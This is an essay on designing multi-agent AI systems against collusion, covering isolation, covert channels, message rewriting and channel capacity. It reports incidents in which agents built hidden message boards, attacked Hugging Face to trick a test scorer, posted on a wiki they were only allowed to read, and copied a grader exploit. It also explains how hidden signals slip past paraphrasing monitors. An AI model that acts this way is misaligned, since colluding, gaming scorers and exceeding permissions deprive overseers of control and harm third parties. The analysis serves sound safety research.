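# System design against collusion among AI agents

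## What is collusion among AI agents, and what can system design do about it?

Collusion among AI agents is cooperation, agreed or unspoken, that breaks the rules of the person or organisation they work for (their principal), or that harms the principal or a third party. Economists and lawyers know the behaviour from price cartels and rigged auctions. It became a problem for computing when firms let programs set prices, and the problem has broadened now that operators give language models jobs alongside other language models, including checking their work.

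Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, define an agent built on a language model as a system that repeatedly plans a step, acts through its tools and observes the result. Surrounding software turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and feeds the results back. A multi-agent system contains at least two agents that can affect what each other does or knows. They may be linked by messages, or just by a folder that both can write to. An operator can create such a system from ten instances of the same model, each with its own instructions and record of events. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found from talks with companies that few firms connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that hand subtasks to parallel workers.

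*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey, sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals. Agents fail to cooperate in both miscoordination, where they share a goal, and conflict, where their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate where cooperation is unwanted. The survey gives two reasons for concern, both of which Drexler had raised in some form in 2022. First, agents acting together may gain abilities that none has alone, such as getting past safeguards. Second, several methods for keeping AI safe depend on agents not cooperating, such as having one model attack another to expose its faults or check its work. If the checker sides with the agent it checks, the check no longer protects the operator.

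### A coder and a reviewer

Suppose one agent writes code and another reviews it, and company rules allow code to go live only if the reviewer judges it sound. Most of their interaction is cooperation the company wants. For example, the reviewer asks for a test, the writer supplies it, and the reviewer approves the code.

A security hole may get through simply because the reviewer overlooked it. If each agent misses one hole in ten, and the misses are independent, both will miss one in a hundred. But *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family share architecture, training text and reward signal. The rate at which both miss a hole then approaches the rate at which each misses one alone, which would be nearer one in ten. This tendency of two agents to be wrong on the same cases is called correlated error. It can let through up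 to ten times as many holes as the company expected, even without collusion.

The reviewer is colluding if it sees the flaw but passes it because of something between it and the writer, such as a request or the expectation that the writer will return the favour. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly defines collusion as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role as a result of interacting with other agents.

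Researchers disagree about whether collusion has to be intentional. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues gave a general formal definition in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, and *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) follows it in considering only realised payoffs, not intent. An operator then doesn't have to establish what a language model intends. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) objects that this omits a crucial element, that the agents must communicate, explicitly or implicitly. The code case suggests why some requirement like this matters. If the company rewards both agents for speed, a shared blind spot earns both of them more at the company's expense, and a test based on payoffs alone would call that collusion.

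So far, detectors that read a model's internal activations don't reliably identify collusion either. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested such detectors on simulated committee votes and code reviews. Some agents in the simulations resembled colluders but were innocent, because they coordinated in private for honest reasons or refused an instruction to collude. One published method scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. Both detected the presence of the instruction, but their results barely reflected whether the agent had followed it. A detector that Mohsin and Rahman trained on agents' free choices did better, at 0.73, so the decision does seem to leave some trace in the activations.

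### How agents coordinate

In the simplest form of collusion, the agents make an explicit agreement. For example, the writer offers to approve the reviewer's code if the reviewer approves the writer's change. Reid and colleagues consider this form the easiest to detect because a monitor can read the offer.

Agents can collude tacitly, without exchanging messages, by observing each other's actions or by reasoning alike. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Hammond and colleagues, citing a study by Assad and others, report that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with more than one. Reid and colleagues, also citing Assad, give a different figure, roughly 36% for markets with two or three competitors. These algorithms had no explicit channel for making a deal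 and were far simpler than language models.

Agents can also hide signals inside ordinary-looking messages (steganography). They can encode a signal in their choice of words or topic, or in an action such as the size or timing of a bid. In an experiment by Motwani and others that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got a covert message past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time. These figures suggest that more capable models succeed more often, but both models are several generations old, so little else can be inferred about current ones.

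The boundaries between these forms are not firm. Hammond and colleagues expect the line between explicit and tacit collusion to blur for agents whose communication looks nothing like ours, and they note that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. Some tacit collusion is therefore very close to correlated error. If the writer and reviewer are copies of one model, both might overlook the hole because they share a blind spot. Alternatively, the writer might plant the hole because it works out that a copy of itself would let it pass, and the reviewer might let it pass on the same reasoning. They would then have colluded without communicating. The company's records could be identical in both cases.

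### What collusion needs

Economic models of cartels give a fair idea of when collusion lasts. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the conditions: a small group meets repeatedly, its members can observe one another and can catch and punish cheaters, the gains are large and clear, outsiders find it hard to enter, and outside monitoring is weak. For AI agents, these conditions reduce to about five needs.

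- **A shared gain.** Each colluder must get something it would not get by doing its job, such as a higher score or progress towards a goal in its instructions.
- **A way to coordinate.** This may be an open message, a hidden signal, observation of the other's actions, or the same reasoning on both sides.
- **A partner whom the agent can recognise and trust.** A writer who sends a bad change to an honest reviewer has exposed itself.
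- **A prospect of future dealings.** Otherwise the reviewer can take its favour today and report the writer tomorrow. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) makes this part of the definition: a strategy is collusive only if the threat of retaliation against deserters holds it up and a third party ends up worse off than under competition.
- **A low chance of detection.** Suppose collusion brings a gain *g* if it goes unnoticed and a loss *L* if it comes to light, which happens with probability *p*. It pays as long as (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pL*, that is, as long as *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*). With a loss nine times the gain, a detection rate above 10% is enough to deter. With no loss at all, no detection rate short of certainty deters anything.

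The list comes from studies of firms that would each rather cheat the others, and AI agents may not need every condition on it to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) looked for credible threats among pairs of pretrained pricing strategies and found none, which suggests that realistic collusion can occur without them. Hammond and colleagues add that agents may collude when their interests already coincide, for instance because they share a goal that their principal does not want. Such agents have no temptation to betray one another, so they need neither trust nor repeated interaction, and a measure that targets only those two conditions would not stop them.

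### Six measures

An operator who decides which agents meet, what they can send each other and what it records can attack most of these needs.

| Measure | What the operator does | In the code-review case | Need it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Removes the paths by which agents can influence or inform one another | The reviewer receives the code and nothing else from the writer | A way to coordinate |
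| Limits on communication | Caps the length, number or format of messages | The writer may add one short note in fixed fields | A way to coordinate, hidden signals above all |
| Logging and rewriting of messages | Keeps every message, and rewrites each into a standard form so that wording and layout carry no extra information | The reviewer reads a neutral restatement of the note, and the company keeps the original | Low chance of detection (logging); a way to coordinate (rewriting) |
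| Random partner matching | Pairs agents by lot | Any of fifty reviewers may get the change | A recognisable partner; future dealings |
| Rotation of overseers | Changes over time which overseer checks which agent | A new reviewer takes over the project each week | A trusted partner; future dealings |
| Different models in different roles | Uses models of different origin, training or type | The reviewer comes from another developer | Coordination by reasoning alike; a recognisable partner |

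None of the six measures removes the shared gain from collusion. Foxabbott and colleagues aim to prevent collusion by changing the game the agents play. Hammond and colleagues, describing that work, list the parts of a game that can be changed: the agents' actions, observations and rewards. The six measures change only actions and observations. Foresight Institute's *Working Group 1*, a workshop session with Lewis Hammond, identified private channels and persistent identity as features that affect how easily agents can collude. Participants also warned that interfering with these features could disrupt desirable cooperation.

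Some measures make collusion harder, and others make it easier to detect. Rotation breaks up a partnership whether or not anyone is watching. With a log, the reviewer can still pass the hole, and the company finds out only if someone reads the record and understands it. Reid and colleagues call the first kind of measure a prevention control and the second a recovery control, which detects a failure under way and limits the damage. A log can also deter collusion but, by the inequality above, only if the colluders lose something when they are detected. The two aims can conflict. Reid and colleagues warn that training agents against whatever a monitor flags gives them a reason to move from open agreement to tacit or hidden collusion, which is harder to see. Idowu and colleagues point out that limits on communication leave an agent with no easy way to report a scheme it belongs to.

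A third approach is to train agents not to collude. Training is meant to change what an agent is inclined to do, whereas the design measures are meant to work even if that inclination is bad. An operator can use both, though one who rents a model may have little control over its training while fully controlling who reviews whom.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on this indirectly, using a written ban instead of training. In each round, two firms run by language models saw the market's history and their own notes, then decided how much of several products to make. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, each specialising in its own products. With no rule against collusion, 50% of 90 runs ended in the most severe of four grades of collusion. With a ban in the prompt, 44.4% did, and for one model, GPT-5 Mini, the average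 grade got worse. With a program that monitored the market and imposed fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, 5.6% did.

So fines reduced collusion among these models far more than instructions not to collude, which had very little effect. But a prompt is a much weaker tool than training, and the program based its fines on market concentration and specialisation, the same quantities the researchers used to grade collusion. The firms therefore had a strong incentive to change those numbers in particular. Profit above the competitive level fell by only about a sixth, and the fines themselves probably explain some of that.

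### What human institutions offer

Fines are one of several practices people have tried against collusion among humans. Idowu and colleagues sort these practices into five groups and look for a counterpart to each among AI agents.

Sanctions make collusion unprofitable, as when the European Commission fined truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016. An operator can sanction an AI agent by cutting its reward, taking away its tools or shutting it out of the system. In simulations by Chica and others, collusion between learning algorithms fell towards zero as the penalty for pricing above the market average rose. Leniency gives colluders a reason to confess first. MAN, one of the truck makers, revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. Similarly, a system could let the first agent that hands over its records keep its reward. Monitoring carries over to AI agents most directly.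 Operators can log messages, actions and memory, use overseer agents, and run audits both at random and on suspicion.

Market design changes the setting to make collusion harder. Auctioneers prefer sealed bids because a cartel member can then undercut its partners without their noticing in time. For AI agents, the paper suggests four measures of this kind: agents submit their work before seeing what the others did, their pseudonyms change, messages follow fixed formats, and the system uses a mixture of models. Governance covers the people and procedures around the system. Regulators rotate staff so that no inspector grows too close to the firms inspected, and an operator can rotate overseers or model versions for the same reason. Of the six measures, logging is monitoring, rotation is governance, and the other four are market design. None corresponds to sanctions or leniency.

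The mapping is a set of analogies. Idowu and colleagues say they have not tested the full range of mechanisms, and they point out places where the analogies fit poorly.

Collusion is harder to attribute among AI agents than among people. Investigators of a human cartel can trace a decision to a person, but with learned behaviour it is very hard to tell which agent, which weights or which stretch of training produced the outcome. If one agent writes a bad change and another approves it, the company may not know whether to replace the writer, the reviewer or the rule that paired them. This weakens sanctions and leniency most, because both need a culprit, while random matching and isolation apply to every agent.

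Agents are also easy to copy and alter, which weakens threats of future punishment. A developer whose "Model A" has a bad record can change 1% of its parameters and release it as "Model A.1" with a clean one. But this can also help the operator, because colluders rely on threats and promises too. An agent has less to gain from doing a favour for a partner that may be gone tomorrow or return with its memory wiped.

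The hardest problem is probably telling collusion from cooperation. A reviewer that accepts the writer's explanation for strange code may be doing its job well or badly, and models with the same training will often agree without colluding. Idowu and colleagues think the line depends on the setting, so a monitor needs a baseline for each kind of work, such as how often honest reviewers approve a certain type of change and after how much discussion. They add that such a baseline may not exist for new uses of agents.

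## Does isolating agents from one another prevent collusion?

To isolate agents, an operator has to find every path by which one can influence or inform another, and messages are only the most obvious. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, trace influence through messages, stored information, group decisions and delegated powers. Between the code writer and the reviewer, four kinds of path matter most:

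- Direct messages, including comment fields and private chats.
- Shared files and memory. The writer can leave a note in a project folder, and the reviewer can read it a week later, after the writer has shut down.
- Shared tools, such as a test server or a search index. One agent's use of the tool may leave traces that the other can see.
- Outputs that become another agent's inputs. Here that means the code itself, with its comments and variable names.

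The company can close the first three, but closing the last would end the review, because the reviewer has to read the code. Isolation between an overseer and the agent it checks is therefore always partial. Agents with separate tasks are easier to isolate, as are two reviewers who judge the same change without seeing each other's verdicts.

A single overlooked channel can undo the isolation of every agent. An operator can cut every direct link among a hundred agents by providing no messaging tool, but one folder that they can all write to reconnects all 4,950 pairs.

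### Covert channels

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described this difficulty in 1973, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from leaking the data. The program might write to storage that others can read, or hide information in a legitimate output such as the bill for its services. It might also use a covert channel, a path that nobody intended for carrying information. Lampson's example was the load on the computer, which one program can vary and another program on the same machine can measure.

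Lampson's strictest remedy was total isolation, under which the confined program may not call any other program, but he thought this impractical. For covert channels that are too difficult to close, he suggested limiting how much information they can carry.

That compromise protects data better than it prevents collusion. Suppose two agents share a tool and one of them can leave a yes-or-no trace in it once a minute. At 8 bits per character, copying out a 2,000-character page would take about eleven days. But telling a reviewer which of a thousand changes to let through would take only ten bits, which the agent could send in ten minutes, and one bit is enough if the two already share a convention.

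Some indirect links between agents involve no signalling. An agent changes a price, a queue or a shared code base as part of its job, and another agent sees the change and responds. To remove such a link, the operator would have to give each agent its own copy of the environment. That works when the agents' tasks are separate, but it would defeat the purpose of a market, which needs many parties to act on the same prices.

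Usually no one in a market has the authority to isolate all the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and from open environments with no common authority. One organisation can impose isolation on all the agents only in the first. Two competing shops, for example, can each restrict their own pricing agent but not the other's.

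### Sellers that talk and sellers that don't

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had language models act as sellers in a continuous double auction and varied whether they could message one another. In this kind of auction, buyers and sellers keep posting offers, and a trade takes place whenever a buyer's offer meets a seller's. The sellers colluded more when they could communicate directly. Collusion also varied between models and changed with oversight and with urgent demands from a superior. Removing the sellers' private channel therefore seems to help, but this doesn't mean that sellers without one will compete.

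Isolating agents might not prevent collusion, as a small example shows. Two sellers each earn 10 per round if both charge a high price and 5 if both charge the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the high price earns 18 for one round, until its rival drops to the competitive price as well. Undercutting therefore gains 8 once and loses 5 in each round of retaliation, so two rounds of retaliation make it unprofitable. The sellers can keep prices high without communicating, as long as each sees what the other charged in the last round. A shop can't hide its prices from competitors while showing them to customers.

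Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can find such strategies by themselves. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation and updated it by trial and error. Its only inputs were recent prices and its own profit, and it could not send messages. After training, the programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist would make over competing firms. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds.

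The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which gave some reason to doubt it would happen in real markets. The effect also weakened with more sellers, as the share of extra profit fell from 85% with two to 64% with three and 56% with four.

Agents built on language models can reach high prices without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents built on GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages or being told to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their prompts greatly affected how high the prices went.

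Later work also suggests that isolating agents doesn't prevent collusion. The firms in *Institutional AI* colluded while working from the market's history and their own notes. The pretrained strategies in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* colluded even without the threat of retaliation that the example above relies on.

Isolation can stop collusion that requires agents to talk, such as trading favours, dividing up customers or sharing a trick, but not tacit collusion among agents that learn about each other from the environment they have to work in. Hiding sellers' prices from each other, as a sealed-bid auction hides bids, would make tacit collusion harder but probably wouldn't end it. A seller whose sales drop from 100 to 20 at an unchanged price can guess that its rival cut its price. Identical models may not need even this evidence, since each can predict the other from its own reasoning.

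The code-review company is better placed than a market regulator to prevent collusion. It can withhold the reviewer's identity from the writer and earlier verdicts from the reviewer, which removes much of the information they would need to trade favours tacitly. The company still has to make sure the agents stay isolated.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI failed to isolate agents that weren't supposed to know about one another. It was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI says it intends its agents to stay isolated in most training and evaluation settings. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher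 from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the agents' messages.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, one of them got stuck and left a request for help in a shared internal service meant for something else. Other agents found it, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the service as an unsanctioned message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

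This was collusion, since the agents broke their principal's rules together and harmed a third party. It was also explicit, since the agents asked for help, assigned work and vetoed one another's plans, all in writing. Isolation ought to stop collusion of this kind, so the incident is evidence that OpenAI hadn't isolated the agents, not that isolation is useless against explicit collusion.

OpenAI had some warning. According to its technical report, agents in training had been leaving each other notes through the same service since May. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert found an improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. In early July, the company restricted the service and replaced it with a fresh copy, which wiped the old messages. Within two days, agents had set up a new board. METR found another that had started about five hours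 earlier, and some traffic that bypassed the service.

So an operator that closes one channel can't assume that the agents are isolated. It has to keep looking for traffic, including where there should be none. OpenAI's own lesson for security is that no single control is fully robust and that each aim needs several independent controls.

The agents' tasks seem to explain much of their search for a channel. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this 22%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. METR reports that many of the unsolved tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw could not give access to the target. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent. An operator could probably reduce agents' motivation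 to get around isolation by removing broken tasks and giving agents an acceptable way to stop.

Cartel theory does not explain the group's cooperation well. METR found very little explicit trade on the board and no sign of free-riding. Some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk so that others could learn from the results. Some of these agents had little to lose because they believed the scorer would fail them anyway, but others gave up large remaining budgets. Removing the prospect of future dealings has little effect on agents like these, so preventing collusion among them depends heavily on isolation.

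Many of the agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that were on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. Some did not see reporting as part of their task or saw no easy way to do it. Others reported to the board instead.

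The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators caught these assistants making errors and giving charitable summaries, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. METR's message counts are therefore more reliable than its claims about motives.

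The test conditions also differed from normal use. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and most of the activity came from an internal research model that it never intended to release. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software of its coding product cut the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%. It is unclear how often this would happen in deployed systems.

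Clark (2026) describes another such case in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*. In mid-June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. Their web search task allowed them to read the internet but not to write on it, yet they used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

### An open channel that carried both cheating and complaints

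*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, posted by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues on 3 September 2026, describes a group of a hundred agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave the agents several channels from the start and told them to collaborate. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents shared the same weights and core instructions and differed only in their randomly assigned mathematical specialities.

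The agents had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The problems ranged from easy exercises to questions mathematicians haven't settled. The agents could use a public board, direct messages and a shared library that automatically published every proof the grader accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and said that anyone who tried would be caught and get no credit.

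The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how the cheating spread. In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs through. The library published that agent's false proofs like any others. Agents browsing for good techniques worked out the trick and copied it, and some later passed it on in messages. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

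Most of the agents did not use the trick. The researchers classed 9% as exploiters, who used it freely, and 5% as converts, who refused at first. Another 62% never noticed it and kept working on real proofs. The converts started using it under competitive pressure, because the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else. They had also seen false proofs go unpunished, and one wrote that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

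How much of this was collusion is debatable. The agents were competing for problems, and any of them could copy from the library without help from the agent that had posted there. The agents that passed the trick on in messages did cooperate against the principal's rules, but "contagion" might be a better word for how the others picked it up.

The remaining 24% resisted without being asked. One agent, prover-beta, checked the library, recognised the false proofs and warned three others directly. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw on its own files and declined to use it. It then posted a warning on the public board and sent the organisers a bug report. Others refused to continue working or proposed repairs to the grader. But none of these agents could remove a false proof or penalise a cheat, and nobody read their complaints until the run ended.

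### Do closed channels drive agents to hidden ones?

Paglieri and colleagues take this as an argument for open channels. They point to the wiki and the Hugging Face incident, where agents without a sanctioned channel made their own, and say that little dissent arose in those hidden channels. In their own swarm, honest agents discovered the trick through the same library that spread it, and used the message tools to warn each other. In The Next Web's summary of their point, cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. They therefore recommend channels that both people and agents can audit. They also want agents to be able to settle disputes and impose graduated sanctions, an idea they take from Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources.

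The study can't establish that. The split into cheats and whistleblowers recurred in independent runs, so it probably wasn't due to chance, but none of the accounts mentions a run without the channels. Yang and colleagues recommend making this comparison by removing the link between the agents and checking whether the effect persists, shrinks or disappears. For the swarm, one could remove the library in one run, the messages in another, and both in a third.

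Isolation might have reduced the number of cheats considerably. Suppose each agent working alone had a 1% chance of finding the flaw. A hundred isolated agents would then produce one cheat on average, compared with 14 in the swarm. There would still be a 63% chance that at least one agent found the flaw, and if all hundred drew on the same pool of problems, that agent could have emptied the pool alone. If each agent had its own set of problems, the damage would have been limited to the cheating agent's set. These numbers are invented, but the benefit of isolation does depend on how hard the flaw was to find and on what the agents shared besides the channels.

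The contrast with the Hugging Face incident is also weak evidence, because the two cases involved different models, tasks and instructions. DeepMind's agents had a complaint line and an explicit warning against cheating, while some of OpenAI's saw no way to report anything. There was also some dissent on the hidden board. METR describes one agent that refused to take part in the attack and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data.

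OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that the habit began as a generalisation from this training. In a later review, it found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training even when the tool was switched off, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. If so, training with a sanctioned channel led the agents to look for unsanctioned ones. That doesn't refute Paglieri and colleagues, since agents that have already learned to collaborate may well look harder for a channel when they have none. But providing a channel during training could create the demand that a channel in deployment is supposed to satisfy.

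An open channel is also unsuitable when agents need to work independently. OpenAI wanted to know what each agent could do by itself, and a second reviewer adds little if it has read the first one's verdict. The case for a readable channel is much stronger when the work requires collaboration, because the agents will need some way to communicate anyway. Clark points out that if agents communicate in a known place, people can watch it and perhaps intervene. But someone has to watch. In DeepMind's run, the open channels made the cheating visible, but it continued to the end because no person was watching and the agents that were watching had no power to stop it.

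An operator can cut off communication between agents while keeping a channel from each agent to a person. A channel to a person would have helped the few OpenAI agents that considered reporting but saw no way to do so. The whole arrangement would have helped prover-beta less, because prover-beta knew about the fraud only from reading the other agents' proofs.

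## How much do narrow channels and rewritten messages restrict hidden signals?

Agents that need each other's messages to do their work cannot be isolated. The reviewer may have to ask why the writer changed a function, and the writer has to answer. The company can still limit how much the answer contains and rewrite it before the reviewer reads it. Information theory can be used to calculate how much hidden information the answer could still carry.

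### Capacity in bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A channel's capacity is the largest number of bits that a receiver can reliably learn from each message. If every message arrives unchanged and the sender can choose from *N* different messages, the capacity is log₂ *N* bits, because finding the right message takes log₂ *N* yes-or-no questions when each question halves the possibilities.

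Suppose the company replaces the writer's note with one of 8 permitted codes, such as "bug fix" or "new feature". Each code then carries at most 3 bits, since 2³ = 8. A 200-character plan takes 1,600 bits at 8 bits per character, so the writer would need 534 codes to send it. But "approve this" takes only 1 bit, so a single code can carry it.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes enforcing such a limit with a program between a language model and the tools it calls. The program passes on requests that appear on a declared list and replaces every other request with the same refusal. With *D* entries on the list, a request carries at most log₂(*D* + 1) bits for any model. The formula adds 1 because a refusal is also a signal. Similarly, a writer that may also send no code has nine options, or 3.17 bits.

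These limits apply to each message, so the possible leakage adds up over a conversation. Tailor (2026) proves in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* that if each message leaks at most a certain amount given everything before it, the whole conversation leaks at most the sum of those amounts, even when the agents adapt to earlier messages. Ten codes can therefore carry up to 30 bits, and an operator has to cap the number of messages as well as their length. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a running account of capacity for each destination agents send data to. It uses a "leaky bucket", a common networking method in which each message adds to a balance that drains at a fixed rate. If a burst of messages fills the bucket, the agents have to wait.

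Three bits are enough to select one of eight detailed plans if both agents already have the same eight in mind, as copies of one model might. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, tested whether two copies of GPT-4 could settle on the same encoding scheme without communicating. The copies agreed about 56% of the time on simple schemes and 16% of the time on complex ones. The rate on simple schemes would be high enough to make a narrow channel useful to colluders.

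However, a channel's capacity usually overstates the room for hidden signals. If the change really is a bug fix and the company can check this, a writer that wants to look honest has to send "bug fix", so the code carries nothing hidden. An agent can hide a signal only in a choice that the task leaves open. An operator can therefore restrict hidden signals by removing such choices, which may hinder the agents less than a tight cap on length.

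### Removing free choices

Canonicalisation does this by rewriting each message into a standard form. For the writer's note, it could work in three steps:

1. **Fixed fields.** The writer fills in a form with fields such as the file changed, the reason and the tests run. Wherever possible, a field accepts only values from a list. A program rejects any note with an unknown field or value.
2. **Standard layout.** The program puts the fields in a set order, writes all numbers to the same precision, and strips out unusual spacing and invisible characters.
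3. **Rewording.** A separate model restates any remaining free text in its own words, and the reviewer sees only the restatement.

A message's layout can carry a hidden signal. Tailor gives the example of an assistant that sends three fields each turn: a tool, a priority and a decision. Three fields can come in six orders, so the order alone can carry 2.6 bits without changing the meaning. If a program sorts the fields, only one order is left. Sorting and rewording don't change when a message arrives, so an operator worried about signals in the timing also has to deliver messages at set times.

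A program can carry out the first two steps identically every time, and anyone can check the result. Rewording is harder to check, but it deals with what is often the largest source of free choices. Suppose the note has 20 places where either of two synonyms would do, such as "fix" or "repair". The writer can then choose among 2²⁰ versions, about a million, with the same meaning. That choice can carry 20 bits, enough to point the reviewer to any line in a million-line program. The rewording model removes all 20 bits if it picks synonyms without regard to the writer's choices.

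The rewording has to be thorough. Suppose a model keeps the writer's word half the time and otherwise picks one of the two words at random. The writer's word then remains three times out of four. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, each word choice carries about 0.19 bits, so the note carries 3.8 bits, averaged over many notes. That is more than the 3 bits that the 8 allowed codes can carry.

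Even perfect rewording preserves the writer's choice of what to say. Suppose four facts about the change are true and relevant, and the note has room for one. The choice of fact carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A faithful restatement of "this affects the login page" is still about the login page, so it still carries the 2 bits.

Tailor proves a general version of this. If a policy accepts *M* different messages, and colluders can choose freely among them and recognise the choice with almost no error, then at least log₂ *M* bits get through. To take this choice away from the agent, Tailor uses a fixed rule driven by public random numbers to select one of the equally acceptable messages, and a checking program rejects any other.

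In the example, the company could pick one of the four facts at random, or make the form long enough to list all four in a fixed order. Either works well if the company knows which facts are true and relevant. But it often relies on the writer to find out, and then the writer can leave a fact off the list of candidates, a choice that neither method controls.

### The limit of ideal paraphrasing

Motwani and colleagues prove that, under ideal paraphrasing, the capacity for hidden signals cannot exceed the entropy of the message's meaning. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify which meaning the sender chose, or −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each meaning. If a message reports one of four equally likely facts, the entropy is 2 bits. If honest writers report one of the facts 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, it is 1.36 bits.

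A colluding writer could get the full 2 bits by choosing each fact equally often, but the rarer facts would then appear far more often than they do in honest notes. A monitor that knew the usual frequencies could notice this even if it couldn't decode the message.

The proof assumes that a model writes a message by first sampling a meaning that suits its situation, then sampling a wording for that meaning. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and samples a fresh wording. The paraphrased message therefore depends on the original only through its meaning, so nobody can extract more information from it than the choice of meaning contained.

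The proof makes the idealised assumptions that meaning and wording separate cleanly, that the paraphraser recovers the meaning without error, and that the new wording does not depend on the old. Motwani and colleagues point out that sentences are often ambiguous. "She has wings" could describe a bird or be a metaphor. They expect this ambiguity, along with imperfect encoding methods, to keep colluders below the limit in practice. But a real paraphraser that carries over some of the old wording, as in the synonym example, can let through more hidden information than the theorem allows for.

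The theorem also gives only a maximum, so it doesn't prove that any hidden signal survives paraphrasing. The paper still describes paraphrasing as an insufficient solution, based on a separate argument that agents working together have real choices about what to communicate. Suppose an agent reports its subtasks in the order it did them, and the order depends on events the paraphraser can't observe. The paraphraser then can't tell whether the agent chose the order for the work or as a signal. It could shuffle the order to be safe, but that would change the meaning and could disrupt the work. I find this argument convincing for planning and negotiation, where there are many reasonable things to say, but much less so for routine reports.

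### Tests of rewriting

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues) found that hidden signals which language models develop under training pressure can survive paraphrasing. *Despite Instructions* (2026) found that rewriting frontier agents' messages disrupted their hidden communication but did not stop it from developing.

Tailor compared several treatments of the same kind of message by testing how well a program, the decoder, could guess a hidden state from the agents' messages. The decoder's advantage is how much more often it guessed right than it would have by always picking the most likely state without reading the messages. With unaltered messages, the advantage averaged 0.315 (31.5 percentage points). Paraphrasing lowered it to 0.241, cleaning up the messages to 0.181, and a fixed schema to zero. Keeping records without blocking anything left it at 0.315.

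In this test, a strict form restricted hidden signals far more than rewording by a model did. The zero means only that the decoders Tailor tried found nothing. Tailor's own theorem implies that a form with several acceptable entries can still carry a signal, and Tailor treats a low score as evidence, not proof. The models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But the differences between tasks fit the theory well. With these models, the decoder's advantage was about 0.35 in planning and negotiation, where agents have many acceptable things to say, and about 0.02 in summarisation, where they have few.

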